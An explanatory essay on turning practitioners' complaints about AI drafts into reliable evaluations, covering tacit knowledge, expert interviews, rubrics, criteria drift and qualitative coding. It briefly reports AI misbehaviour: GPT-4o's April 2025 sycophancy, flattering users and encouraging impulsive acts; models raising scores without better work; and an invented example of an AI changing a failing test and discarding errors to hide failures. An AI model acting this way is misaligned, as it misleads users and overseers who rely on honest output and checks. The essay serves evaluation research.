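# Turning practitioners' complaints about AI output into reliable evaluations

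## What is a craft-level complaint, and why try to measure it?

A craft-level complaint is a practitioner's objection to a particular piece of work, judged by the standards of the trade. An editor makes one by calling an article padded, as does a programmer who rejects a change because nobody will be able to maintain it. Practitioners have always complained about each other's work, and they now complain about AI drafts too. The companies that build AI systems have good reason to listen, because experienced practitioners notice faults that automatic tests miss. But a single complaint about one document is hard to act on, especially when the person making it can't say exactly what is wrong. Developers need an evaluation signal, which is a repeatable measurement of output quality that they can use to compare, approve or train AI systems.

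### Complaints from four trades

Suppose an editor opens a 900-word news article about a town council vote. The grammar and facts are right, but the result of the vote comes in the sixth paragraph, after five that explain, in slightly different words, why local government matters. The editor's complaint is padding. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI-generated material. Five of them mentioned density, or how much substance a text has for its length.

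The translator's example is also invented. A French business letter closes with *Je vous prie d'agréer, Madame, l'expression de mes sentiments distingués*, and the English version closes with "I beg you to accept, Madam, the expression of my distinguished sentiments". A translator would complain that this is too literal. It renders every word, but an English correspondent would have written "Yours sincerely", and a reader who sees the longer version may wonder whether the writer is joking.

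Clinicians supply real cases, because many of them now use AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, analysed 484 comments from clinicians' forums on Reddit. One commenter had seen a child with a metabolic disease. The scribe listed every manifestation as a separate problem with its own plan, and recorded nothing of the half-hour conversation about the child's illness. A colleague who opens that note has to search for what mattered and will not find it. The complaint is older than AI. An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026), a site for physicians' essays, makes it about notes that clinicians pad with templated text to satisfy billing rules. Not all clinicians share the complaint. Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*,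 interviewed 22 physicians who had tried a scribe. Of the 18 comments about length, 15 were negative, but one physician thought the fuller notes were "maybe better".

A programmer might complain about an AI system that adds a discount to an online shop by pasting the same price calculation into four files. The shop charges the right price and all the tests pass, but the next person to change the calculation must find all four copies and will probably miss one.

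Practitioners also complain about plain errors. Atiku and Olakotan quote one note in which a 77-year-old man's new kidney medicine, Kerendia, had become Kyleena, a contraceptive device. That is also a craft-level complaint, but anyone with the right drug list can check it. Padding, literalness, a buried finding and unmaintainable code are harder to check because they depend on what a later reader or colleague will need from the work.

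### Judgments without a stated rule

Practitioners often see such faults before they can describe them. Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the classic explanation. A tacit judgment, in this sense, is one that a person makes reliably without being able to state the rule behind it. People can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance. They can recognize an acquaintance at a glance, but any description they gave would fit millions of other people. British police at the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a suspect's likeness, and even that was only one clue among others. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks, Polanyi wrote, but learn to diagnose at the bedside.

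In Polanyi's explanation, an expert attends to the whole (this note is bad) while relying on many small clues, and is aware of the clues mainly through what they add up to. When the expert focuses on a single clue, it stops working as a clue. Anyone can try this by repeating the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, until the word loses its meaning. If Polanyi was right, asking an editor to list what is wrong with a text may disturb the judgment that the question was supposed to capture.

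A second difficulty is that an expert could be right that a translation is bad but wrong about why. Polanyi cited an experiment with a similar result, in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right moments, but named the wrong syllables when questioned.

Polanyi thought that taking a whole apart can deepen a person's understanding of it, provided they then put it back together, though the analysis will always be incomplete. For measuring quality, this suggests keeping the expert's overall verdict alongside the list of faults and checking occasionally that the two still agree.

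### What general benchmarks leave out

A general benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme that a machine can apply, such as exam questions with one right answer or programs that must pass a set of tests. This makes it cheap to run and easy to repeat, but a fault that the marking scheme doesn't cover won't lower the score.

The best evidence of how much this matters comes from programming. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An automated grader runs tests on each proposed fix. METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the grader. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed,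 even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected fixes had bugs that the tests had missed, so craft does not explain the whole gap. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

METR notes that the AI systems had one attempt and none of the feedback that human contributors normally get, and it expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark for a different reason, which it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Test material had gotten into models' training data, a problem called contamination.

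Once somebody has named a craft fault, a benchmark can test for it. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) is a set of programming tasks that adds checks of how the code is structured to the usual tests of whether it works. AI coding tools solved 36.2% of the cases, and some of the programs that failed had passed every functional test. The tools did worst at controlling which parts of a program depend on which others, succeeding in 2 of 46 attempts. That figure is rough because only two cases covered the skill.

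### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a company overruling its experts' sense that something was wrong concerns the tone of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The main source is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

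In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, engineers added a reward signal, a score that steers a model during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI then ran offline evaluations, which tested each candidate version on stored prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In A/B tests, it gave a small share of users a new version and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company internally called a "vibe check".

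The offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some of the expert testers, however, reported that the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints about flattery started almost at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model was also validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. Late on Sunday the company changed the system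 prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". It said the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks and promised to add one. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals, even when measures such as A/B tests look good.

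In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) considers trusting the numbers over the vibe checks the biggest mistake. Nathan Lambert (2025), a researcher who writes about how companies train these models, is more forgiving in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He points out that models that feel odd are common during development, that it can be very hard to say what is off about one, and that researchers tend to trust what they can measure.

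Lambert's point affects how much we can conclude from the episode. It is one case, and it became famous because the testers turned out to be right. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report how many earlier updates felt wrong to a tester but caused no trouble. If testers raise doubts about half of all updates, a doubt is weak evidence of a problem, and a company that acted on every doubt would hold back half its updates.

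It is also unclear how far the testers had identified the fault. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, from three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a channel on the company's chat system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the team used the word in conversation but it was absent from the formal test reports. Either way, the people making the decision had figures on one side and only a feeling on the other. If someone had named the fault and counted how often each candidate showed it, they would have had figures for both.

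### Complaints about the work and objections to AI

Practitioners also object to AI for reasons unconnected with any particular output, such as worries about their jobs, about whose consent the system's makers obtained, or about an employer's order to use it. The comments that Atiku and Olakotan collected contain both kinds of complaint. One clinician, rereading AI-drafted notes, found nothing wrong "except they're a little wordy and the narrative flow is weird". Another warned colleagues who use a scribe: "You are training your replacement." Better notes would satisfy the first clinician but wouldn't address the second's worry, and might make it worse.

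A complaint is craft-level if it would still apply had a human colleague handed in the same work, and it is about the use of AI if it would still apply to flawless work. Objections to the use of AI may be well founded, and a hospital may owe its staff and patients an answer to them, but they do not belong in a score for the quality of notes.

Many remarks are hard to sort. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular software projects for pull requests, or proposed code changes, that maintainers had marked as AI slop. They found 1,786 in 76 projects and categorised the maintainers' reasons. Some reasons were plainly about the code, as with the 64 changes that did not fix the problem and the 122 that made no sense to the maintainer. In 141 cases the contributor had broken the project's policy on AI, and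 in 9 the maintainer opposed AI contributions on principle. But in 117 cases the only reason was that the change looked AI-generated, and in 439, the largest group, the maintainer gave no reason. Two projects account for 339 of those 439. We cannot tell from a comment like "Looks AI to me" alone whether it is a tacit judgment about a real fault or attribution bias, a change in judgment caused only by a belief about who or what made the work.

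### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if the same work gets roughly the same mark from a second rater, or from the first rater a month later. METR's study shows how far skilled people can fall short of this. Along with the AI-written fixes, its maintainers reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they would have merged only about 68% of the human ones. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted scores 50%. The correction is crude because it treats every rejected human fix as noise, even though the reviewers were working without their usual automatic checks. The maintainers rated around 85% of the human fixes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so the disagreement was often about finishing touches.

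A measurement is valid if it captures what its users want to know. Word count is a perfectly reliable measure of padding, because a computer will count the same article the same way every time. But its validity is poor, since a long contract may contain no padding and a short press release may be mostly padding. Shaib and colleagues could compute verbosity from the length of passages and sentences, but they relied mostly on human experts for relevance and coherence because they lacked a good automatic measure. The thumbs-up clicks at OpenAI probably had a similar weakness. Taken together, many users' clicks may well have been a reliable measure, but only of what pleased people in the moment.

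In practice, the two properties conflict. A team needs reliability because marks that vary with the rater cannot reflect the quality of the work very well. But the quickest way to improve reliability is to score only the faults that are easy to count, which may not be the ones practitioners were complaining about.

Turning a complaint into a signal takes several stages, and teams often repeat some of them. Researchers collect practitioners' judgments, by interviewing them or watching what they correct, and sort these into failure types, each defined well enough for other people to recognise. They test for bias by having practitioners judge work without knowing who or what made it. They check how far raters agree and decide how to handle disagreements. Then they build a score, usually from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking an output. Because experts are slow and expensive,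 researchers may train or prompt a language model to apply the rubric. Afterwards, they have to revalidate the score with practitioners, because experts' standards shift as they see more AI output and a model trained to raise a score can learn to do so without producing better work.

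## How can an expert's unspoken judgment be drawn out?

When asked what makes an AI draft bad, experts tend to give vague answers. An editor might say that an article doesn't flow, or a clinician that a summary feels unsafe, but nobody else could use either remark to find the same fault in another document. Scoring forms don't solve this problem. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), the people who marked chatbot answers sometimes gave good marks alongside negative comments, sometimes gave no reason for a mark, and often confused one criterion with another.

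Part of the trouble is that the question asks for a general rule, and if Polanyi was right, the expert has never needed to put that rule into words. But the expert can usually report what they were looking at when they became uneasy, and what they did next. Elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing out and recording an expert's knowledge or judgment, therefore starts from particular cases. *BC Protocol* (2026) traces several of its main techniques to the 1980s and 1990s, when engineers questioned specialists to build expert systems, programs that ran on if-then rules.

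*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives an example of the kind of answer an interviewer hopes for. A weather forecaster explained that she predicted when fog would lift by looking toward downtown and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. No official procedure would include such a rule, but anyone at the same window could test it.

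### Going back over one incident

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s while interviewing fire commanders. They concluded that experienced commanders seldom compare options. A commander recognises a familiar kind of fire, thinks of the usual response, and carries it out unless something looks wrong. If experts work this way, "Why did you choose that?" is a poor question, because the expert often considered no alternative and may have to invent a comparison to answer.

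Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe the interview in stages. The interviewer first helps the expert choose a real incident, preferably from the last three months, that a less experienced person might have handled badly. The expert then tells the whole story while the interviewer mostly listens. Next, they build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each point. After that, the interviewer goes back through the timeline with probes, prepared questions that each target one kind of knowledge. Some probes are about cues, such as the color of the smoke at a fire, and others are about alternatives, including ones that only somebody else would have chosen. One asks how a less experienced person might have acted differently. Another asks the expert to pick the most similar past case and describe the differences. Going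 over the incident repeatedly helps people remember more, as it does with eyewitnesses.

In one study, the method produced a list of the cues by which paramedics recognised heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared, and the list became the basis for a training video. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes the method's use with programmers who are expert at debugging. Klein and MacGregor found that cues were hardest to obtain for quick decisions based on recognition, and easier when the expert had had time to deliberate. An editor's rejection of a paragraph at a glance is one of these quick decisions. However, the interviewer can show the editor the same paragraph again, which is not possible with an event such as a fire.

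The method also takes a lot of skill and time, and some complaints don't need it. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) recommends this type of interview only for thinking that is hard to put into words. A clinician who spots the wrong drug name in a note, for example, can explain the problem without one.

### Quicker methods

Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published a simpler procedure, called applied cognitive task analysis, in 1998. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* summarises its four steps. Suppose the expert is an editor who reviews AI-written articles.

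1. For the task diagram, the editor divides the job into three to six steps and marks the ones that need judgment. Checking names might not need much, but deciding what to cut would.
2. In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for real examples of expertise at those steps, such as a time when the editor noticed something that others had missed. The interviewer follows up each example by asking about cues and about the mistakes a beginner would make.
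3. In the simulation interview, the editor works through a difficult case in instalments, perhaps an AI article that the interviewer reveals paragraph by paragraph. At each point the interviewer asks what the editor makes of it and would do about it.
4. The interviewer collects the results from several experts in a cognitive demands table, which lists the difficult judgments with their cues and common errors.

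Militello and Hutton knew their simplified method would be less accurate than the full one, but they wanted something non-specialists could use. They tested it by teaching it to graduate students, who interviewed fire commanders and naval electronic warfare specialists and then revised training courses for both jobs.

A think-aloud session relies less on memory, because the expert says whatever comes to mind while doing the task. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues listened to nine people who build products on language models as they marked AI outputs. When participants said "I guess" or "sure" in a questioning tone, the researchers could tell where they were unsure of their own standards, which the marks alone would have hidden. The instruction to the expert needs careful wording. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who wrote the standard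 book on the method, distinguished between voicing thoughts and having to explain them, because explaining can change the thinking. The method also reveals little when an expert rejects a draft in two seconds, because they won't have many thoughts to voice.

Experts have to describe even less when they compare near-identical pairs. The interviewer takes one output, changes a single feature and asks which version is worse. If an editor calls a paragraph robotic, the interviewer might remove its opening sentence in one copy and its stacked adjectives in another, and see which copy the editor prefers to the original. But somebody has to guess what to change, and removing a sentence also shortens the paragraph, so the editor may be reacting to the length. Researchers can also compare outputs that experts have already scored. Attune, the tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), helps users find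 what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from outputs with other scores.

### From "this feels unsafe" to a checkable statement

This case is invented, but its probes are close to Klein and MacGregor's. A hospital doctor has refused to sign an AI-drafted discharge summary, the letter that tells a patient's family doctor what happened in the hospital. The patient is a 72-year-old man who takes warfarin to prevent blood clots and came in with pneumonia. At first, the doctor can only say, "This summary feels unsafe."

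The interviewer first asks for the story: "Take me through it from the moment you opened the summary." The expert read the diagnosis and the list of medicines, went back up to the account of the patient's stay, and then opened the drug chart. The interviewer writes this down as a timeline and uses it to ask more questions. "Where were you when you first felt uneasy?" She was at the list of medicines. "What were you looking at?" She was looking at the warfarin, listed at 3 mg a day. "Is 3 mg wrong?" No, it matches the chart. "Then what did you expect to find when you went back up?" She expected an explanation for the lower dose, because the patient had come in on 5 mg.

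The complaint is now about a missing sentence, but the interviewer doesn't yet know why the sentence matters. The interviewer asks, "What would a doctor in their first month have done?" The expert says they would have compared the list with the chart, seen that the two agreed, and signed. The interviewer then asks, "What could happen if you had signed it too?" The hospital had cut the dose because the antibiotic was strengthening the warfarin. A family doctor who didn't know that might raise the dose too early, and the patient could bleed. Or they might leave it at 3 mg after the antibiotic was finished, and the patient could have a clot. Finally, the interviewer asks, "How was the most similar summary that you were happy to sign different?" The expert says it also had a changed dose, but it gave the reason and the date of the next blood test.

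The interviewer proposes that, for every medicine the hospital started, stopped or changed, the summary must give the change, the reason and the date of the next check. The doctor objects that nobody needs all this for a few days of acetaminophen. She would limit the requirement to medicines that could do harm before the next appointment if the dose were wrong. Only a doctor could apply that limit, so they agree on a list of blood thinners, insulin, opioids and a few others. A second person with the summary, the chart and the list can now say whether the summary meets the requirement, but the check will miss a dangerous change to a drug that isn't on the list.

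Finally, the interviewer shows her two copies of the summary that differ only in the missing sentence. If she would sign the longer copy, the statement probably covers her complaint. If it still feels unsafe to her, something else is wrong, and they go back to the timeline.

### Criteria drift

The doctor changed the rule as soon as she thought of a case it didn't fit. Shankar and colleagues saw people do this repeatedly and named it criteria drift, the change in a rater's standards that comes from seeing more outputs. Their participants used EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. Some checks were ordinary code, and others used an LLM judge, a language model that marks the output of AI systems. The sample task was to extract the names of things such as companies from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, with suggestions from a language model, and marked outputs as good or bad.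 EvalGen then selected the checks that agreed best with their marks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most items. Another hadn't considered whether the model should return "#Nike" or "Nike" until both appeared. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. One person marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

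People therefore need criteria to mark outputs, but have to start marking to discover them. Criteria written in advance are incomplete because the writer can list only the faults that come to mind, and a new system will produce others. The criteria's wording will also be vague wherever no case has tested it. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. Their study of nine people on one small task is limited evidence for so general a claim, but I think the reasoning would hold without it. According to the review *SoK* (2026), some qualities in law, such as persuasiveness, may have no fixed criteria at all.

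Drift may not always be an improvement. The participants who went from "every" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have grown used to what the model could do. A team can guard against the second possibility by keeping each version of a criterion and re-marking some early outputs with the final one.

### Experts, lay users and models

*Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) examines what people add at each stage. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, a group of people who had used such services, and GPT-4o wrote criteria for answers to the same requests, first from the request alone and then after reading three AI answers.

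For a request about breakfast cereal and blood sugar, a dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugars and at least 10% for both fiber and protein. A lay user wrote that the suggested foods should be high in fiber. GPT-4o's criterion was that the explanation "includes potential cereal substitutions", which an answer recommending a worse cereal would meet. The experts overlooked some things, however. The lay users asked for diagrams in the mathematics answers, which none of the teachers did, and only GPT-4o's criteria included matching the language to the student's grade.

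The experts wrote most of their knowledge-based criteria before they saw any answers. Afterwards they added criteria about layout, wording and omissions such as allergens, but they rarely changed what they had already written. Shankar's participants rewrote their rules more readily, perhaps because they had no professional standards for extracting names from tweets, or because they marked more outputs. So a list an expert writes in advance may be incomplete without being wrong. Szymanski and colleagues also noticed that participants could easily say what they liked or disliked in an answer but struggled to turn that into a criterion. The interview methods are meant for that step, but the study didn't use them.

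GPT-4o is an old model, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *RubricBench* (2026), language models judged answers better with human-written criteria than with their own, by about 26%, and the gap was much the same for Gemini 3 Pro as for weaker models. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), on financial research, the standard generators named most of the expert's criteria but left out the specific values, just as GPT-4o's criterion called for a substitute cereal without stating how much sugar was too much. A generator with expert guidance included the values more often. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), model-written criteria followed the experts' criteria more closely when an answer got worse than when it got better.

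### What happened in one development team

Few teams can spend as much time on elicitation as these studies did. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team whose three developers were building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. A researcher spent 12 weeks inside the team in the summer of 2025. The developers first drafted criteria from advice they found online, but realised that these criteria were generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts.

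The experts began by making the guiding questions for the LLM judge more descriptive. Then they compared chatbot answers with the judge's scores and disagreed with some of the scores, so they clarified wording, adjusted the scales and added context. But they couldn't rerun the judge to see what difference an edit made, and their changes stayed small. Trying out the chatbot themselves led to no major changes in the criteria either. Some experts had trouble remembering that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. One suggested editing the criteria live and watching the scores change.

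Soon afterwards, the developers took over scoring the chatbot's answers because the work had proved too tedious for the experts. Scoring meant reading each conversation in full, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a mark with a justification. The developers reasoned that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the LLM judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. To the extent that the judge was adjusted to match the developers' rankings, it reflected their estimate of expert judgment, and the study reports no test of how accurate that estimate was.

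The technical lead also suspected that a criterion on which most answers scored perfectly was "not important". That makes sense for comparing two models, but not for approving one. Even if a summary generator stated every dose change correctly for a year, the doctor in the example would want to know about the first failure. The study covered one small team at one university, so it doesn't show how common such handovers are, but the pressures behind this one, tired experts and developers with a schedule, are not unusual.

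### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Interviews and think-aloud sessions largely rely on experts to say what caused their judgments. The electric-shock experiment that Polanyi cited gave some reason to doubt such reports. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson went further in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), arguing that people often have no access to the causes of their judgments and offer plausible reasons instead. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one on the far right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

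Polanyi's other worry, that analysis disturbs the judgment, has experimental support too. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with trained tasters than those who only rated them. Wilson and Schooler thought that people who look for reasons give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. The students were not experts, and the judgment of a professional taster or an experienced editor may be harder to disturb. Still, the interviewer should record the expert's overall verdict before asking about reasons.

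Some evidence suggests, however, that experts can say how much different qualities matter to them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers how important each of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, was to them in a research idea. The researchers then rated ideas on each quality and overall. Weighting the quality ratings by their stated importance predicted the overall rating well. But this is a fairly easy test, because if good ideas tend to score well on most of the eight qualities, almost any set of weights would predict the overall rating. Experts also seem to make mistakes when they assign weights. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), 10 of 48 rubrics written by experts gave more of the score to requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential. Some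 of that may be disagreement between experts, which needs separate treatment.

### Inferring the rule from many judgments

The statistical reply to Nisbett and Wilson is to stop asking the expert for the rule and work it out from the expert's decisions. Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) is the classic case. The researcher collects many judgments, records the cues present in each case, and fits an equation:

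overall mark = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is the value of one cue in a case, each b is the weight the expert's marks imply for that cue, and b₀ is the mark when every cue is zero. Suppose an editor marks 300 articles out of ten and says that the bad ones are too long. An assistant records each article's length, how many points it repeats, and whether it buries the news. If the fitted weights are −1.5 for each repeated point, −2 for buried news and almost zero for length, then the editor was probably objecting to repetition, which was more common in the long articles.

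Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. For most of the clinicians, an equation fitted to their own judgments matched the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinician had. The usual explanation is that the equation applies the same weights every time, whereas a person gets tired or distracted. Researchers in a study by Zhang and colleagues were inconsistent when they rated one idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by only 0.44 points, which may be chance, but individual ratings varied so much that only a change of more than 4.4 points on the ten-point scale would confidently indicate a real change of mind. But the weights implied by the researchers' ratings stayed stable.

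An equation like this needs many judgments, on cases that vary enough to tell the cues apart. If every article that repeats itself is also long, no calculation can show which of the two the editor minds. Somebody must also have thought of the cues and recorded them, so interviews are still needed to suggest cues, which the equation can then test. Clinical psychologists already had test scores to use as cues, but for a cue such as a buried finding, someone would have to score each article first.

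A simple equation also misses exceptions. It adds up faults, but the doctor's rule about warfarin applies only if the dose has changed, so someone has to build that condition in. A fault that appears twice in 300 cases will barely affect the weights, even if it could kill a patient. The equation also reproduces the expert's prejudices along with their skill. If an editor marks down anything that looks AI-written, the equation will too, even in the occasional case where the editor would have judged the text fairly.

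A newer version of the same idea uses a language model to produce written instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o tutoring conversations in which a child makes an arithmetic mistake, with replies from both novice and expert tutors. GPT-4o then wrote out the steps the experts seemed to be following. The researchers compared these steps with a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing expert tutors. GPT-4o wrote better replies with the inferred steps than with the guide, and people with no experience of tutoring mathematics also came closer to expert level when they used the inferred steps.

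An expert can read such steps and correct them, which is hard to do with a column of weights. GPT-4o also scored the replies, although experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 to check its scoring. More importantly, the steps could help someone write a good reply, which is what Cho and colleagues tested, without being the steps the experts follow. This matters for evaluation, where the steps must also lead to the experts' verdicts on bad work. As in the warfarin case, one can check this by applying the inferred rule to outputs the experts have not yet seen and finding out whether they agree with the verdicts.

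## How do scattered complaints become a list of failure types?

The interview about the discharge summary ended with one precise statement, but a team that gathers complaints from many practitioners has hundreds of imprecise ones. Practitioners may word the same fault differently or use one phrase for more than one fault. If ten programmers call a code change "too long", for example, a developer can't tell whether there is one fault to fix or several.

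Social scientists sort such material by qualitative coding. They attach short labels, called codes, to pieces of text, group the codes into categories, and define the categories in a codebook that other people can apply. When the text consists of complaints about AI output, the categories can become failure types. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), an analysis of 1,000 errors by models that handle both text and images, describes the usual steps. In open coding, the researcher labels each item without a preset list of codes. In constant comparison, the researcher checks each new item against the existing codes and adjusts those codes. In axial coding, the researcher groups related codes into broader categories.

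### Ten complaints about code

Suppose a researcher has collected these ten invented remarks from programmers who review AI-written code, and has given each a first label.

| Remark | First label |
|---|---|
| "It pasted the same date code into three files." | copied code |
| "We already have a function for this. It wrote a new one." | ignored existing function |
| "Way too long. I asked for one button and it reformatted the whole file." | too long |
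| "Way too long. It built a plug-in system for a setting with two values." | too long |
| "The test failed, so it changed the test." | changed test |
| "It catches the error and throws it away, and every line has a comment telling me what the line does." | discarded error; obvious comments |
| "My manager counts how many AI suggestions I accept." | acceptance count |
| "The project doesn't allow AI code and he submitted it anyway." | broke AI rule |
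| "Nobody's going to hire juniors after this." | junior jobs |
| "I can just tell it's AI." | looks like AI |

The researcher can merge "copied code" and "ignored existing function" into one failure type, duplicated logic, because both leave the program with several versions of the same calculation. But a reviewer can see copied code in the change itself, and needs to know the rest of the program to notice that a function already exists. A team that plans to check for the two faults with different tools might therefore prefer to keep them as separate types.

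The label "too long" covers two different complaints. One programmer wanted one button and objects to edits that nobody requested. The other objects to an elaborate design for a simple need. Telling the AI system to leave unrelated code alone would satisfy only the first programmer, so the researcher replaces the label with two types, unrequested edits and needless structure.

The remark about errors and comments contains two complaints, so the researcher splits it. The researcher groups the discarded error with the changed test under "hidden failure" because in both cases the AI system silenced a warning without fixing the problem. The complaint about obvious comments becomes a separate type.

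For the remaining remarks, the researcher asks what each one is about. The acceptance count is an employer's decision, the broken rule is a matter of project policy, and junior jobs depend on the market. Better code would not resolve any of these complaints, so the researcher lists them separately from the failure types. It is unclear what "I can just tell it's AI" is about, so the researcher could show the programmer the code again and ask what gave it away. If nothing more specific comes out, the remark stays unsorted.

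The ten remarks produced five failure types. Real remarks often mix complaints more closely, as in "They make us use it, and now I review thousand-line changes all day". Being made to use AI is a complaint about the employer, but the size of the changes may be a fault in the output, so the researcher would again split the remark.

### Writing the codebook

A name such as "hidden failure" is not enough for a second person to work with. A codebook entry might read:

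- Definition: the change stops an error or a failed test from showing without fixing its cause.
- Include: deleting or weakening a test; catching an error and doing nothing with it.
- Exclude: changing a test because the requester wanted the program to behave differently; catching an error and reporting it.
- Example: "The test failed, so it changed the test."
- Needed to judge: the original request, the change and the old tests.

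Without the exclusions, a conscientious rater would mark every edited test as a fault, even when the programmer had asked for the edit.

The codebook also needs a rule for outputs with more than one fault. If each output gets a single label, the most common fault can depend on the order in which faults are checked. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) used a language model to look for several kinds of fault in wrong answers to mathematics problems. A program then checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first that fitted. Half of the wrong answers had evidence for more than one category. One category, compositional collapse, meant that the model answering the problem had noticed a detail the problem depended on and later dropped or misused it. Depending on the order of the checks, this category accounted for anything from 26% to 76% of failures,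 and swapping two checks changed the most common fault in 11 of 12 models. A safer rule is to let raters mark every type that applies and to report how often each one occurs.

### When to stop, and whether the list works

Researchers usually stop collecting when new material adds no new codes, a point called saturation. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea in 1967, but many later studies simply declared that they had reached it. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, propose a calculation. The researcher counts the different codes in the first four to six interviews, then the new codes in the next two or three, and divides:

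share of new information = new codes in the latest interviews ÷ codes in the first interviews

If the first five interviews yield 40 codes and the next two add 2 more, the new codes equal 5% of the original 40. That meets the looser of the two thresholds Guest and his co-authors suggest. The stricter one allows no new codes.

Saturation is weak evidence that no rare faults remain. Guest and his co-authors cite a calculation that if one person in ten would raise a theme, a researcher would need 29 randomly chosen participants for an 80% chance of hearing it at least twice. *Reading, Not Thinking* stopped after 50 errors in a row without a new code. A fault that causes 1% of errors has about a 60% chance of being absent from 50 randomly chosen errors. That may not matter if the fault is padding, but a hospital would want to search deliberately for rare, dangerous faults.

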